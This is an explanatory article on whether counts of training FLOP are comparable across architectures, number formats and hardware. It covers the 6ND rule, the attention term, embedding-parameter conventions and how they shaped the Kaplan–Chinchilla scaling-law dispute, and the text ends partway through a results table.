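# Do counted floating-point operations measure the same quantity across architectures, precisions and hardware?

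## What is counted, and when two counts measure the same quantity

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model. Developers, researchers and regulators usually express it as a count of floating-point operations (FLOP), where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two floating-point numbers. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for the original Transformer, the 2017 network whose design most language models still follow. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, from the chip maker NVIDIA (2025), puts a frontier model at tens to hundreds of yottaFLOP (one yottaFLOP is 10²⁴ FLOP).

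Researchers use training FLOP counts to fit scaling laws, which predict how good a model will be or how large it should be, and lawmakers set FLOP thresholds above which a developer has extra duties. Both uses assume that 10²⁴ FLOP in one training run is equivalent to 10²⁴ FLOP in another, even if the two runs used different model designs, number formats and chips.

The definition of a floating-point operation is not fully settled. Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines it as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". An assignment stores a value and involves no arithmetic, so someone who read the Act literally would count more operations than an engineer would.

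### Floating-point numbers

Computers hold real numbers in a binary form of scientific notation. A floating-point number has a sign, a mantissa (or significand) that holds its digits, and an exponent that sets the position of the binary point. For example, 6.5 is +1.101 × 2², with 1.101 in binary. The digit before the point is always 1, except for zero and the very smallest numbers, so the formats do not store it. The number 6.5 therefore needs only three mantissa bits (101). With two, the nearest choices are 6 and 7, and the chip has to round. Adding mantissa bits makes the steps between neighbouring numbers smaller, while adding exponent bits widens the range.

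*Training LLMs with MXFP4* (Tseng, Yu and Park, 2025) lists how the common formats divide their bits, and *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022) gives the largest value each of the two 8-bit formats can represent. The largest values of the other formats follow from how their bits are divided.

| Format | Total bits | Sign | Exponent | Mantissa | Largest value |
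|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 64 | 1 | 11 | 52 | about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ |
| FP32 | 32 | 1 | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP16 | 16 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 |
| BF16 | 16 | 1 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 8 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 57,344 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 8 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 448 |
| NVFP4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6, before scaling |

NVFP4's 4 bits can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with either sign. To compensate, the format groups numbers into blocks of 16 and gives each block an 8-bit scale factor, and the whole array also gets one FP32 scale. If a block's scale is 64, 384 is stored as 6 and 96 as 1.5, while a 10 in the same block is rounded to 0. Including its share of the block's scale, each number takes 4.5 bits.

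### Matrix multiplication, training and scaling laws

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Nearly all of them are in weight matrices, and the model mostly multiplies the tokens' numbers by these matrices, layer after layer.

Multiplying an $m \times k$ matrix by a $k \times n$ matrix gives a matrix with $mn$ entries. To compute each entry, the computer multiplies the $k$ numbers in a row by the matching numbers in a column and adds the products, which takes $k$ multiplications and $k-1$ additions. The total is $mn(2k-1)$ operations, or about $2mkn$. For a 2 × 3 matrix times a 3 × 2 matrix, the exact count is 20 and the approximation gives 24. But in large models $k$ is in the thousands, and at $k = 4096$ the error is only one part in 8,192.

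A multiply-accumulate is one multiplication followed by one addition, which chips usually perform as a single fused instruction. Lemieux and Overton (2026), in *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point*, count it as two operations. Epoch AI does too, because chip performance figures usually follow that convention. Epoch AI also notes that some authors report multiply-accumulates instead, and that some profilers (programs that tally a model's operations) count each one as a single FLOP.

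Training repeats three steps. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of tokens and predicts the next token at each position, and the loss measures how bad those predictions were. In the backward pass, the computer works back from the loss through the layers to find the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each parameter changed a little. The computer then adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

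Tseng and colleagues count three matrix multiplications for one layer, which takes in $m$ tokens with $k$ numbers each and outputs $n$ numbers per token. The forward pass multiplies the $m \times k$ inputs by the weights. The backward pass multiplies the gradients of the outputs once by the weights, to get gradients for the previous layer, and once by the inputs, to get gradients for the weights themselves. Each multiplication takes about $2mkn$ operations, so the layer takes about $6mkn$. Dividing by its $kn$ weights and the $m$ tokens gives about six FLOP per parameter per token. The 6ND rule (training compute ≈ 6 × parameters $N$ × training tokens $D$) applies that figure to the whole model.

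These operations can differ in format, even within one run. When NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model in NVFP4, it kept 16% of the linear layers in BF16 and several other parts of the computation in BF16 or FP32. Within a single NVFP4 multiplication, the chip multiplies 4-bit inputs but adds the products in a wider format, so "an NVFP4 operation" describes only the format of the inputs. Epoch AI counts all these operations equally. Its documentation page *Estimation* rules out any multiplier for format, so an FP16 operation and an FP32 operation each add one to the total.

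A scaling law ties some property of trained models to the scale of their training, typically by a power law:

$$y = q\,C^{a}$$

Here $C$ is training compute, $y$ is the property, and $q$ and $a$ are constants that researchers fit to a set of training runs. On logarithmic axes the law is a straight line with slope $a$. If $y$ is the loss (measured above some floor), $a$ is negative, because more compute lowers the loss. If $y$ is the best number of parameters for a given budget, $a$ is about 0.5, according to the blog guide *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP*, which describes the 2022 "Chinchilla" experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues. They fixed several budgets $C$, trained a range of models at each one, trading parameters $N$ against tokens $D$ while keeping $6ND = C$, picked the size with the lowest loss, and fit a line through the selected sizes. With an exponent of 0.5, a hundred times more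 compute calls for ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens. In this procedure, $C$ is calculated from a formula, not measured on a machine.

### An amount, a rate and three counts

FLOP is an amount of computation, and FLOP/s is a rate. A chip's rate can be calculated from its design. According to course notes from the University of Washington, NVIDIA's A100 has 432 cores, each running at 1,410 million cycles per second and performing 512 FLOP per cycle, which gives 312 × 10¹² FLOP/s, the same as the specification. The 512 comes from an 8 × 4 × 8 matrix product, counting each multiply-accumulate as two operations.

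Writers often use "FLOPs" for both a number of floating-point operations and a number per second, and the forum post *Avoid the abbreviation "FLOPs"* advises against this. In the comments, a reader was not certain which meaning each "flops" had in a chat message about OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Another commenter pointed out that the fastest supercomputer of the time ran at about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, so the 10²³ figure for GPT-3 could not be a rate. That machine would take about 28 hours at full speed to perform 10²³ operations.

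Once the amount is separate from the rate, there are still three different amounts that go by the name of training compute.

The *model count* is the number of operations a formula gives for training a model, based on its architecture and number of training tokens. Epoch AI's figure for the original Transformer is an example. A forward pass takes about 3.1 × 10⁸ FLOP per token, and the forward and backward passes together take three times that. Training ran for 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens each, which gives a total of 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

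The *executed count* is the number of operations the chips performed, and it is often larger than the count from the formula. To save memory, many runs discard intermediate results of the forward pass and recompute them during the backward pass, which adds about a third more operations according to the *IsoFLOP* guide. The way engineers spread the work over chips can add many more. In an exercise from *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online book How To Scale Your Model, a 4 × 8 × 4 grid of chips divides a matrix product along two dimensions and repeats the same work along the third. The chips therefore perform four times the operations in the formula.

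The *capacity count* is calculated from the hardware as number of chips × time × peak rate × utilization, where utilization is the share of the peak rate that the run achieved, and is usually an estimate. For OpenAI's image model ImageGPT, Epoch AI takes 2,500 days of one V100 chip at 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s, assumes a utilization of 0.3 and gets 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. The peak rate is also an assumption, because it depends on the number format, which OpenAI did not state. Epoch AI guessed FP16. For another model, MedBERT, it estimates that not knowing the format or whether the run used the chip's matrix units could change the result by a factor of 4.

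The three counts can differ for the same training run. Suppose a company trains a model of one billion parameters on one trillion tokens, using 256 chips with a peak of 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s for exactly one day, and recomputes every forward pass once. The model count by the 6ND rule is 6 × 10²¹. The executed count, which includes the recomputation, is 8 × 10²¹. Someone who knows only the chips and the duration, and assumes the 30–50% utilization that Epoch AI calls typical, would get a capacity count between 6.6 × 10²¹ and 1.1 × 10²². All of these figures can correctly be called "training compute". Epoch AI prefers the model count where it has the details, because the capacity count depends on a guessed utilization, but its database includes both kinds of estimate and records the method in a separate field.

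### The constant-ratio test

Two counts can differ and still measure the same quantity if they always differ by the same factor, as miles and kilometres do. Driving distance and driving time also increase together, but their ratio depends on the road and the traffic, so they can rank the same journeys differently.

The constant-ratio test compares two counting rules, A and B, by applying both to the same set of training runs and dividing B's count by A's for each run. If the ratio is the same for every run, A and B measure the same quantity in different units. If the ratio varies, the next step is to find out what it varies with.

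Suppose rule A counts multiply-accumulates and rule B counts additions and multiplications separately. One run has 3 × 10²⁰ operations under A and 6 × 10²⁰ under B, and a bigger run has 9 × 10²⁰ and 18 × 10²⁰. B's count is twice A's for both runs, so the bigger run is three times the smaller under either rule. A scaling law fitted to B's counts has the same exponent $a$ as one fitted to A's, and only the constant $q$ changes. The choice of rule causes a problem only when it is not stated. For example, a legal threshold of 10²¹ "operations" applies to the bigger run under B but not under A.

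If the ratio between two counts depends on architecture, the counts can rank models differently. In a hypothetical example, rule A counts only multiplications by weight matrices, and rule B counts all arithmetic. The rest of the arithmetic adds 10% in design X and 50% in design Y. An X model with 12 × 10²² FLOP under A then has 13.2 × 10²² under B, while a Y model goes from 10 × 10²² to 15 × 10²². The Y model used less compute under A but more under B, so a claim that it gets better results from less compute could be true under A but is false under B. Two X models compare the same way under both rules, so a research group that trains only one design may never notice the problem.

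The ratio can also depend on scale, in which case the two counts give different scaling-law exponents. Suppose A and B agree on a run of 10²⁰ FLOP, but B's count rises steadily relative to A's until it is ten times as large at 10²⁴ FLOP by A's count. Over that range the best model size grows a hundredfold. Compute grows by a factor of 10⁴ under A, giving an exponent of 0.5, and by 10⁵ under B, giving 0.4. Both fits are correct for their own counts, but A's exponent gives the wrong model size for a budget counted by B. For a 10⁵-fold increase in that budget, it recommends a model 316 times larger, when the best model is only 100 times larger. A tenfold drift is large, and if the ratio only doubles over the same range, B's exponent is about 0.465.

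No real ratio is perfectly constant, so the test needs some tolerance. The gap between $2mkn$ and $mn(2k-1)$ varies with the width of the matrix, but it is too small to matter. Epoch AI gives the estimates it labels "confident" an uncertainty of a factor of three either way, and a 10% difference between designs is negligible by comparison. A drift with scale is harder to dismiss even when it is small, because it shifts the counts for all large runs in the same direction and so does not average out.

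Precision may well produce such a drift. A rule that weights each operation by the bits of its inputs would count an FP8 operation as a quarter of an FP32 one. Epoch AI says that training typically ran in FP32 before 2019, so this rule and the plain count would have agreed for almost all models from that period. Training runs have since grown while their formats have narrowed. Lemieux and Overton list DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 among the models trained with 8-bit formats, so across a database that spans those years, the ratio of the weighted count to the plain count falls as compute rises. Within a single scaling study whose runs all use one format, the ratio would stay constant.

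The test shows only which comparisons, if any, depend on the choice between two rules, not which rule is better.

The question is whether the different rules for counting training compute keep a constant ratio to one another when the architecture, precision or hardware changes. If they do not, "10²⁴ FLOP" refers to several different quantities, and we need to ask which of them, if any, the scaling laws and legal thresholds apply to.

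## The 6ND rule, and what attention and long contexts add to it

Many published figures for training compute come from the 6ND rule, which counts six FLOP per parameter per training token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), the OpenAI study that prompted most of the later work on scaling laws, used the rule. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, calls it "the standard approximation" and applies it to about a dozen recent models. The European Commission's guidance on the AI Act also uses it.

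### Six operations per weight

The factor of six is easiest to see from a single weight. Suppose a weight of 0.5 connects one of a layer's inputs, which is 3 for the current token, to one of its outputs. In the forward pass, the computer multiplies 3 by 0.5 and adds the result, 1.5, to the output, which takes two operations.

In the backward pass, suppose the gradient of that output is 0.2. The computer multiplies 0.2 by the weight and adds the result, 0.1, to the gradient of the input, which is used to compute the previous layer's gradients. It also multiplies 0.2 by the input and adds the result, 0.6, to the weight's gradient, which is summed over every token in the batch. These are four more operations.

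For a whole layer, with inputs $X$, weights $W$, outputs $Y = XW$ and loss $\mathcal{L}$, the two backward products are:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial X} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial Y}\,W^{T} \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W} = X^{T}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial Y}$$

For $N$ weights and $D$ tokens, the forward pass takes $2ND$ floating-point operations and the backward pass takes $4ND$, the split that the research group EleutherAI gives in its 2023 guide *Transformer Math 101*.

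The total is $6ND$ only if four things are true of the training run, and each of them is false of some runs:

- Every parameter belongs to a weight matrix and takes part in the computation for every token. Embedding tables break this, because the computer only looks up a row in them, and so do mixture-of-experts models, which use a fraction of their parameters for each token. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, gives Google's T5 models three operations per parameter, because only half of their parameters are active for a given token.
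- Each token goes through one forward pass and one backward pass. If a run recomputes intermediate results to save memory, the forward cost can rise from $2ND$ to as much as $4ND$, according to EleutherAI, and the total to $8ND$. Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates text and then learns from it, also costs more. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), researchers count $8N$ per generated token: $2N$ to generate it and $6N$ to train on it. If a second, reference model also scores the text, they add another $2N$. In the other direction, a developer who freezes a matrix during fine-tuning can skip its weight gradient, which leaves four operations per weight.
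- A multiplication and an addition count as two operations. Someone who counts multiply-accumulates gets $3ND$.
- All arithmetic that involves no weights is negligible. For normalization, activation functions and the optimizer, this is close to true. GPT-3's training began with batches of 32,000 tokens, and an optimizer that performs about a dozen operations per parameter after each batch adds less than 0.001 to the six. But it can be badly wrong for attention.

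*How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) accepts that real compute varies with the implementation, and uses a factor of 6 for every run to keep this variation out of its results. This keeps runs comparable within the study, but $6ND$ then measures model size times data and doesn't reflect any other difference in how much arithmetic the runs needed.

### GPT-3

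GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, is the usual worked example. It has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens:

$$6 \times (1.75 \times 10^{11}) \times (3 \times 10^{11}) = 3.15 \times 10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}$$

The GPT-3 paper gives 3.14 × 10²³, which differs slightly because the paper's table puts the parameter count at 174.6 billion. The factor of six in the table comes from the same calculation, with two operations per active parameter in the forward pass, multiplied by three to include the backward pass.

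The OpenAI researchers left out attention for simplicity because it "typically uses less than 10% of the total compute" in the models they analyzed. We can check how accurate that simplification was by calculating the attention term.

### The attention term

In an attention layer, each token collects information from the other tokens in its context. The layer first multiplies the token's numbers by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value, each a list of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is the model's width. A fourth matrix processes the result. The weights in all four matrices are part of $N$, so the 6ND rule covers these multiplications.

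The 6ND rule omits the operations that compare and combine tokens in attention. For each token, the model compares the query with the key of each of the $s$ tokens in the context. Each comparison multiplies two lists of $d$ numbers pairwise and adds up the products, which takes about $2d$ operations, or $2ds$ in total. The model then converts the resulting scores into proportions, multiplies each of the $s$ values by its proportion and adds up the results, which takes about another $2ds$. Splitting the $d$ numbers among several attention heads doesn't change the total. The comparisons and the weighted sum multiply data by data, not by the model's weights, so they cannot appear in a formula that contains only $N$ and $D$.

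The forward pass therefore spends $4ds$ operations per token per layer on attention. The backward pass costs twice as much, because each of the two products has two inputs and the computer needs a gradient for both. With $L$ layers, the count per token is:

$$6N + 12\,L\,d\,s$$

Google used this formula for its PaLM model, as *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) reports, and the training library TorchTitan uses it today. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) applies it to a model with 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and a context of 8,192 tokens, and gets 57.9 billion operations per token, of which attention accounts for 12.9 billion. The model has about 7.5 billion parameters outside its embeddings, so the count is 7.7 operations per parameter per token instead of 6.

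The attention term is easier to judge as a fraction of $6N$. A standard transformer layer has four $d \times d$ matrices for attention and two $d \times 4d$ matrices in its feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. That makes $12d^2$ weights per layer, so $6N = 72Ld^2$, and:

$$\frac{12Lds}{72Ld^2} = \frac{s}{6d}$$

Attention's share of the operations grows with the context length $s$ and shrinks with the width $d$, but doesn't depend on the number of layers, which cancels out. Attention adds as many operations as all the weight matrices together when $s = 6d$.

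Other authors put this break-even point elsewhere. Kaplan and colleagues give the forward pass as $2N + 2Lsd$, which has only half the attention term and leads to a fraction of $s/(12d)$. They don't explain the half, but *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) traces it to causal masking. A language model learns to predict the next token, so each token may attend only to itself and the tokens before it. The first token attends to one position and the last to all $s$, an average of about $s/2$. The 2022 Chinchilla study by Hoffmann and colleagues and a later one by DeepSeek both count twice as many operations for attention as Kaplan and colleagues do, probably because they include the masked half.

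How To Scale Your Model puts the break-even at $s = 8d$ for a different reason. The book counts the masked half of the attention matrix, but its example has a gated feed-forward part, with three $d \times 4d$ matrices instead of two. The layer then has $16d^2$ weights, $6N$ is $96Ld^2$, and the fraction is $s/(8d)$. At a width of about 8,000, attention takes more operations than the weights beyond about 64,000 tokens. Many developers shrink the gated matrices to about $d \times \tfrac{8}{3}d$, which returns the layer to $12d^2$ weights and the break-even to $6d$.

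These numbers depend on the size of the feed-forward part, which is a property of the model, and on the counting convention, which may include or omit the masked half. *ForgeTrain* (2026), a paper on using AI to write training software, leaves the masked half out of its operator-by-operator count, while TorchTitan includes it.

### Short and long contexts

The table applies both conventions to standard transformers of three shapes.

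| Width $d$ | Context $s$ | Attention ÷ 6N, masked half counted | Attention ÷ 6N, masked half left out | Operations per parameter per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,288 | 2,048 | 2.8% | 1.4% | 6.2 or 6.1 |
| 4,096 | 8,192 | 33% | 17% | 8 or 7 |
| 4,096 | 131,072 | 533% | 267% | 38 or 22 |

GPT-3 has the shape in the first row. Its documents were often shorter than 2,048 tokens, but OpenAI packed several into each sequence without masking them from one another, so every sequence has the full length. If all 96 layers used full attention, the omitted attention term would be about 8.7 × 10²¹ FLOP and would raise the total from 3.14 to 3.23 × 10²³. The term is larger than OpenAI's whole count for the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, but it is under 3% of the big model's total, so leaving it out was clearly reasonable. The true figure is lower because GPT-3 alternates full attention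 layers with sparse ones, in which each token attends to only some of the others, though *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022) calls the savings negligible for models with more than 100 billion parameters.

In the third row, with a context of 131,072 tokens, attention takes over five times as many operations as the weights, or 2.7 times if the masked half is not counted, so the 6ND rule omits most of the arithmetic.

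Even in a wide model, attention takes more operations than the weights once the context is long enough. *Context Parallelism for Scalable Million-Token Inference* (2024) counts one forward pass of Meta's Llama 3 405B, which is 16,384 wide, over a million tokens. The weights take 8.1 × 10¹⁷ operations. Attention takes 4.1 × 10¹⁸ even without the masked half, about 5 times as many, as $s/(12d)$ predicts.

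*Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) extends the context windows of Meta's Llama-2 models and gives 131,072 tokens as an example of a context limit, but still estimates training compute as $6ND$. The smallest Llama-2 model is 4,096 wide. If its training sequences filled a 131,072-token window, it would be the model in the third row, and its true count per token would be several times the estimate.

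### Windows, document boundaries and state-space layers

The $s$ in these formulas is the number of tokens each token can attend to during training. It can be far smaller than the context window a developer advertises.

Beam, a mixture-of-experts model from the company Reflection, has a context window of one million tokens but was pretrained on sequences of 16,384, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It has 52 layers and 23.4 billion active parameters, so the 6N term is 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations per token. Its attention heads have a combined width of 6,144. At the pretraining sequence length, full attention in every layer would add 6.3 × 10¹⁰ operations per token, or 45% of the 6N term.

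But only about one layer in six uses full attention. In the others, each token attends to a sliding window of 512 tokens, so 512 replaces $s$. The average over Beam's layers is about 3,200 tokens instead of 16,384. That cuts the attention term to about 9% of 6N, or about 5% if we leave out the masked half of the full layers.

Document masking reduces it further. Like OpenAI, Reflection packed several documents into each sequence, but it only let tokens attend to their own document. A document of length $s_i$ then needs attention work in proportion to $s_i^2$, so the effective context is:

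$$s_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\sum_i s_i^2}{\sum_i s_i}$$

A sequence of 16,384 tokens that contains one document of 8,192 tokens and eight of 1,024 has an effective context of 4,608 tokens. This is longer than the average document, which has about 1,800 tokens, because most of the attention operations occur inside the long one. Full attention takes 28% of the operations it would take without the mask, provided that the software skips the masked comparisons instead of computing and discarding them.

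Reflection extended Beam's context window in a second training stage, using 850 billion tokens in sequences of 32,000 and then 100 billion in sequences of 512,000. At 512,000 tokens, the attention term could reach 2.4 times 6N if a single document filled each sequence and we count the masked half. Those 100 billion tokens are about 0.4% of all the tokens Beam saw before post-training, so attention at that length adds at most about 1% to the count for the whole run. An estimate that applied the advertised window to every training token would be far too high.

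A state-space layer keeps a fixed-size summary of the earlier tokens and updates it with each new one, so the number of operations per token doesn't depend on context length. The update includes some arithmetic without weights, but this grows with the width times the size of the summary, while the weight multiplications grow with the width squared. For a wide model that uses only these layers, $6ND$ is therefore close to the full count at any context length. Recent hybrids, such as NVIDIA's Nemotron-H and IBM's Granite 4.0-H (both from 2025), keep a few attention layers among many state-space ones. If one layer in ten uses attention and the layers have similar numbers of weights, the attention term is a tenth of what the formula gives for a full transformer.

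### Applying the constant-ratio test

For standard transformers with full attention, the full count divided by the 6ND count is $1 + s/(6d)$, where $s$ is the context length and $d$ is the width. This ratio is the same for two runs only if they have the same $s/d$. Developers have no reason to keep $s/d$ fixed, so in general the two counts do not differ by a constant factor. How much this matters depends on which runs we compare.

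In most scaling studies, the runs use the same context length and differ in model size. Bigger models are wider, so the ratio of the full count to 6ND falls toward 1 as compute grows. The smallest GPT-3 model has 12 layers, a width of 768 and 125 million parameters. Full attention would add 30% to its 6ND count and 2.8% to that of the largest model, which has about 1,400 times as much compute. Over that range, an exponent of 0.5 for the best model size under 6ND would become about 0.52 under the full count. The actual change is smaller because of the causal mask and GPT-3's sparse layers.

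*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* compares the two counts for 16 models used in a scaling fit, with between 5 million and 902 million parameters and a context of 2,048 tokens. The full count, which excludes the masked half of attention, was 1.11 times the 6ND count for the smallest model, 1.21 times at 37 million parameters and 1.10 times for the largest. The ratio rises at first because the output matrix, which turns the model's final numbers into a score for each of about 50,000 vocabulary entries, holds most of the weights in the smallest models, so attention adds relatively little to their count.

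The researchers point out that the choice of count wouldn't affect the scaling law if the ratio between the two counts were constant. The ratio only varied between 1.1 and 1.2, so the two laws were similar, but they diverged under extrapolation. At the compute budget of Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model from the Hoffmann study, the full count predicted a best model about 16 billion parameters larger than the 6ND count did. If the Chinchilla law is right, the full count did slightly worse, but the researchers couldn't tell which count was more appropriate. So using the 6ND rule instead of the full count probably makes little difference to a scaling law for models of this kind at a fixed, short context, at least within the range of the data.

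Attention makes up a larger share of the operations in small models. In *ForgeTrain*, it accounts for 18.8% of all operations for a model with 0.5 billion parameters and a context of 4,096 tokens, not counting the masked half of attention. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), which is about making small models capable, uses a different formula from earlier studies because the attention term could not be ignored.

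When context length varies between runs, $6ND$ misses the resulting difference in compute. Two runs of the same model, 4,096 wide, on the same number of tokens have identical $6ND$ counts even if one uses a context of 2,048 and the other 131,072. Under the full count, the long-context run used 5.8 times as much compute, or about 3.5 times if the masked half of attention is left out. A scaling law that measures compute as $6ND$ would treat any benefit of the longer context as requiring no extra compute.

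The same thing happens when a developer compares architectures. Reflection judged changes to Beam's design by their compute efficiency, which is the compute the old design would have needed to reach the new design's loss, divided by the compute the new design used. It treated a change of more than 5% as real. If the compute were measured with 6ND, a switch from windowed to full attention in every layer would appear to add no compute, because the numbers of parameters and tokens stay the same. At Beam's pretraining length and without document masking, the switch adds roughly 16 to 33% to the full count, depending on whether we include the masked half. A small improvement in loss could then pass the 5% threshold even if the new design was less efficient.

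Whether the attention term matters when comparing published models depends on the size of the gap between their counts. The table in *ÜberWeb* gives 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and 1.6 × 10²³ for Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, and no plausible attention term at ordinary training lengths would reverse that tenfold difference. But the table's figure for Liquid AI's LFM-2-2.6B, 1.5 × 10²³, is within a few percent of Llama's. At a context of a few thousand tokens, attention could add more than that difference to either model, so we can't tell from the 6ND counts which of the two took more arithmetic to train.

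## Embedding layers, mixture-of-experts models and other counting choices

The 6ND rule needs only two numbers, the parameter count $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$, but researchers disagree about which parameters to include in $N$. Some parameters are never used in a multiplication, while others are used for only a fraction of the tokens or several times per token. Developers usually publish a single parameter count that ignores these differences.

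### The input table and the output matrix

A language model uses its vocabulary, a fixed list of tens of thousands of tokens, at both its input and its output. At the input, an embedding table holds one row of $d$ numbers for each of the $v$ tokens, where $d$ is the model's width. When the token "cat" comes in, the computer copies its row, which takes no arithmetic. The table needs arithmetic only during training, when the computer adds $d$ gradient numbers to that row.

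At the output, the model scores every vocabulary entry as a possible next token by multiplying $d$ numbers by a full $d \times v$ matrix. This takes $2dv$ operations per token in the forward pass and $6dv$ in training. With a vocabulary of $v = 50{,}000$ tokens and a model width of $d = 1{,}000$, the input embedding table and the output matrix each have 50 million parameters. In training, the table takes about 1,000 additions per token, while the matrix takes 300 million operations.

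If $N$ is used only to predict arithmetic, it should include the output matrix and leave out the input table. Some models use a single matrix for both, a practice called weight tying. Their total parameter count is close to the right $N$ because it includes the shared matrix once.

Researchers differ on whether to count the embedding table and the output matrix. Kaplan and colleagues excluded embeddings because doing so made their loss curves more regular, and they seem to have left out the output matrix as well. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* counts only the output matrix, and reports that one of the three methods in the Chinchilla study counts both.

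The table below applies the three conventions to models from their experiments, which have a vocabulary of 50,432 tokens and no weight tying.

| Layers × width | N with neither | N with output matrix | N with both | Output matrix ÷ neither | Both ÷ neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 96 | 0.33 million | 5.2 million | 10.0 million | 15.6 | 30 |
| 10 × 384 | 17.7 million | 37.1 million | 56.4 million | 2.1 | 3.2 |
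| 30 × 1,504 | 826 million | 902 million | 978 million | 1.09 | 1.18 |

The output matrix holds 94% of the smallest model's weights and 8% of the largest model's. At GPT-3's size, with a width of 12,288, it would hold about 0.35%. The share shrinks because the vocabulary matrices grow in proportion to $d$, while the other weights grow roughly as $d^3$ if the developer adds layers in proportion to the width. The choice therefore fails the constant-ratio test, and because the ratio varies with scale, the choice can change scaling-law exponents.

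### The Kaplan–Chinchilla dispute

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues reported that the best model size for a compute budget $C$ grows as $C^{0.73}$, while in 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found $C^{0.50}$ in the Chinchilla study. With a hundred times more compute, the best model has 29 times as many parameters and 3.5 times as many training tokens under the first law, and ten times as many of each under the second. Kaplan's law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that many of these models were too big for the amount of text they were trained on, and their own model, Chinchilla, outperformed larger ones trained with similar compute.

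Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the disagreement arose because Kaplan and colleagues had not fitted their learning-rate schedule to each training budget. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters, and the schedule lowers it during training. Two papers from 2024 tested this explanation and found that counting choices mattered more.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, asked what the Chinchilla study would have found if it had counted parameters the way Kaplan did. They began with the Chinchilla formula for the loss of a model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens:

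$$L = \frac{N_c}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{D_c}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

The first term is the loss from having too few parameters, the second is the loss from having too few tokens, and $E$ is a floor on the loss of any model. If $C = 6ND$, the best $N$ grows as $C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$. Epoch AI's refit of the Chinchilla data has $\alpha = 0.348$ and $\beta = 0.366$, so the exponent is 0.51.

Pearce and Song then needed to convert total parameters $N_T$ into non-embedding parameters $n$. Fitting the sizes of the Chinchilla models gave them:

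$$N_T = n + 47{,}491\,n^{1/3}$$

The cube root appears because the vocabulary matrix grows as $d$ and the rest of the model as $d^3$. The two parts are the same size at about 10 million non-embedding parameters. In much smaller models, nearly all the parameters are in the vocabulary matrix, so $N_T$ grows only as $n^{1/3}$. This replaces $\alpha$ with $\alpha/3$ in the formula for the exponent, raising the exponent from 0.51 to 0.76.

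For sizes in between, the exponent rises to almost 1 at around two million non-embedding parameters, then falls back toward 0.51 for large models. The slope of a straight line fitted to compute and best model size therefore depends on which model sizes the researchers included.

Kaplan's models had between 768 and 1.5 billion non-embedding parameters. Pearce and Song simulated 20 models over nearly the same range, calculated their losses from the Chinchilla formula, and fitted a power law using non-embedding parameters and compute. The exponent was 0.78, or 0.74 with the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues originally published. Both are close to Kaplan's 0.73, even though the losses came from the Chinchilla formula.

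They also trained five tiny models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million total parameters each. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out embeddings. Giving each model several training budgets with matching schedules, as the Chinchilla study did, changed the exponent from 0.46 to 0.49, a small change in the wrong direction for Hoffmann's explanation.

The same counting choice affects the law that relates loss to compute. In Kaplan's law, loss falls as $C^{-0.057}$, while in Epoch AI's refit of Chinchilla, it falls toward a floor as $C^{-0.178}$. Pearce and Song got an exponent of −0.069 when they fitted their simulated data with Kaplan's counting and Kaplan's formula, which has no floor.

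### More than 900 training runs

Porian and colleagues repeated Kaplan's experiment with real models. They trained their 16 model sizes on two datasets and, as in the Chinchilla study, fitted a power law to the best size at each compute budget. Then they corrected one feature of Kaplan's method at a time. The table shows their results on the RefinedWeb dataset, with the best model size under each law for Chinchilla's compute budget of 5.88 × 10²³ FLOP. Chinchilla has about 70 billion parameters.

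| Setup | What changed | Exponent | Recommended size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's method, output matrix not counted | Starting point | 0.835 | 3 trillion |
| Output matrix counted | Counting | 0.706 | 787 billion |
| Shorter warmup as well | Training | 0.602 | 292 billion |
| Shorter warmup, with learning-rate decay | Training | 0.571 | 183 billion |
| Shorter warmup, with tuned optimizer settings and no decay | Training | 0.497 | 77 billion |

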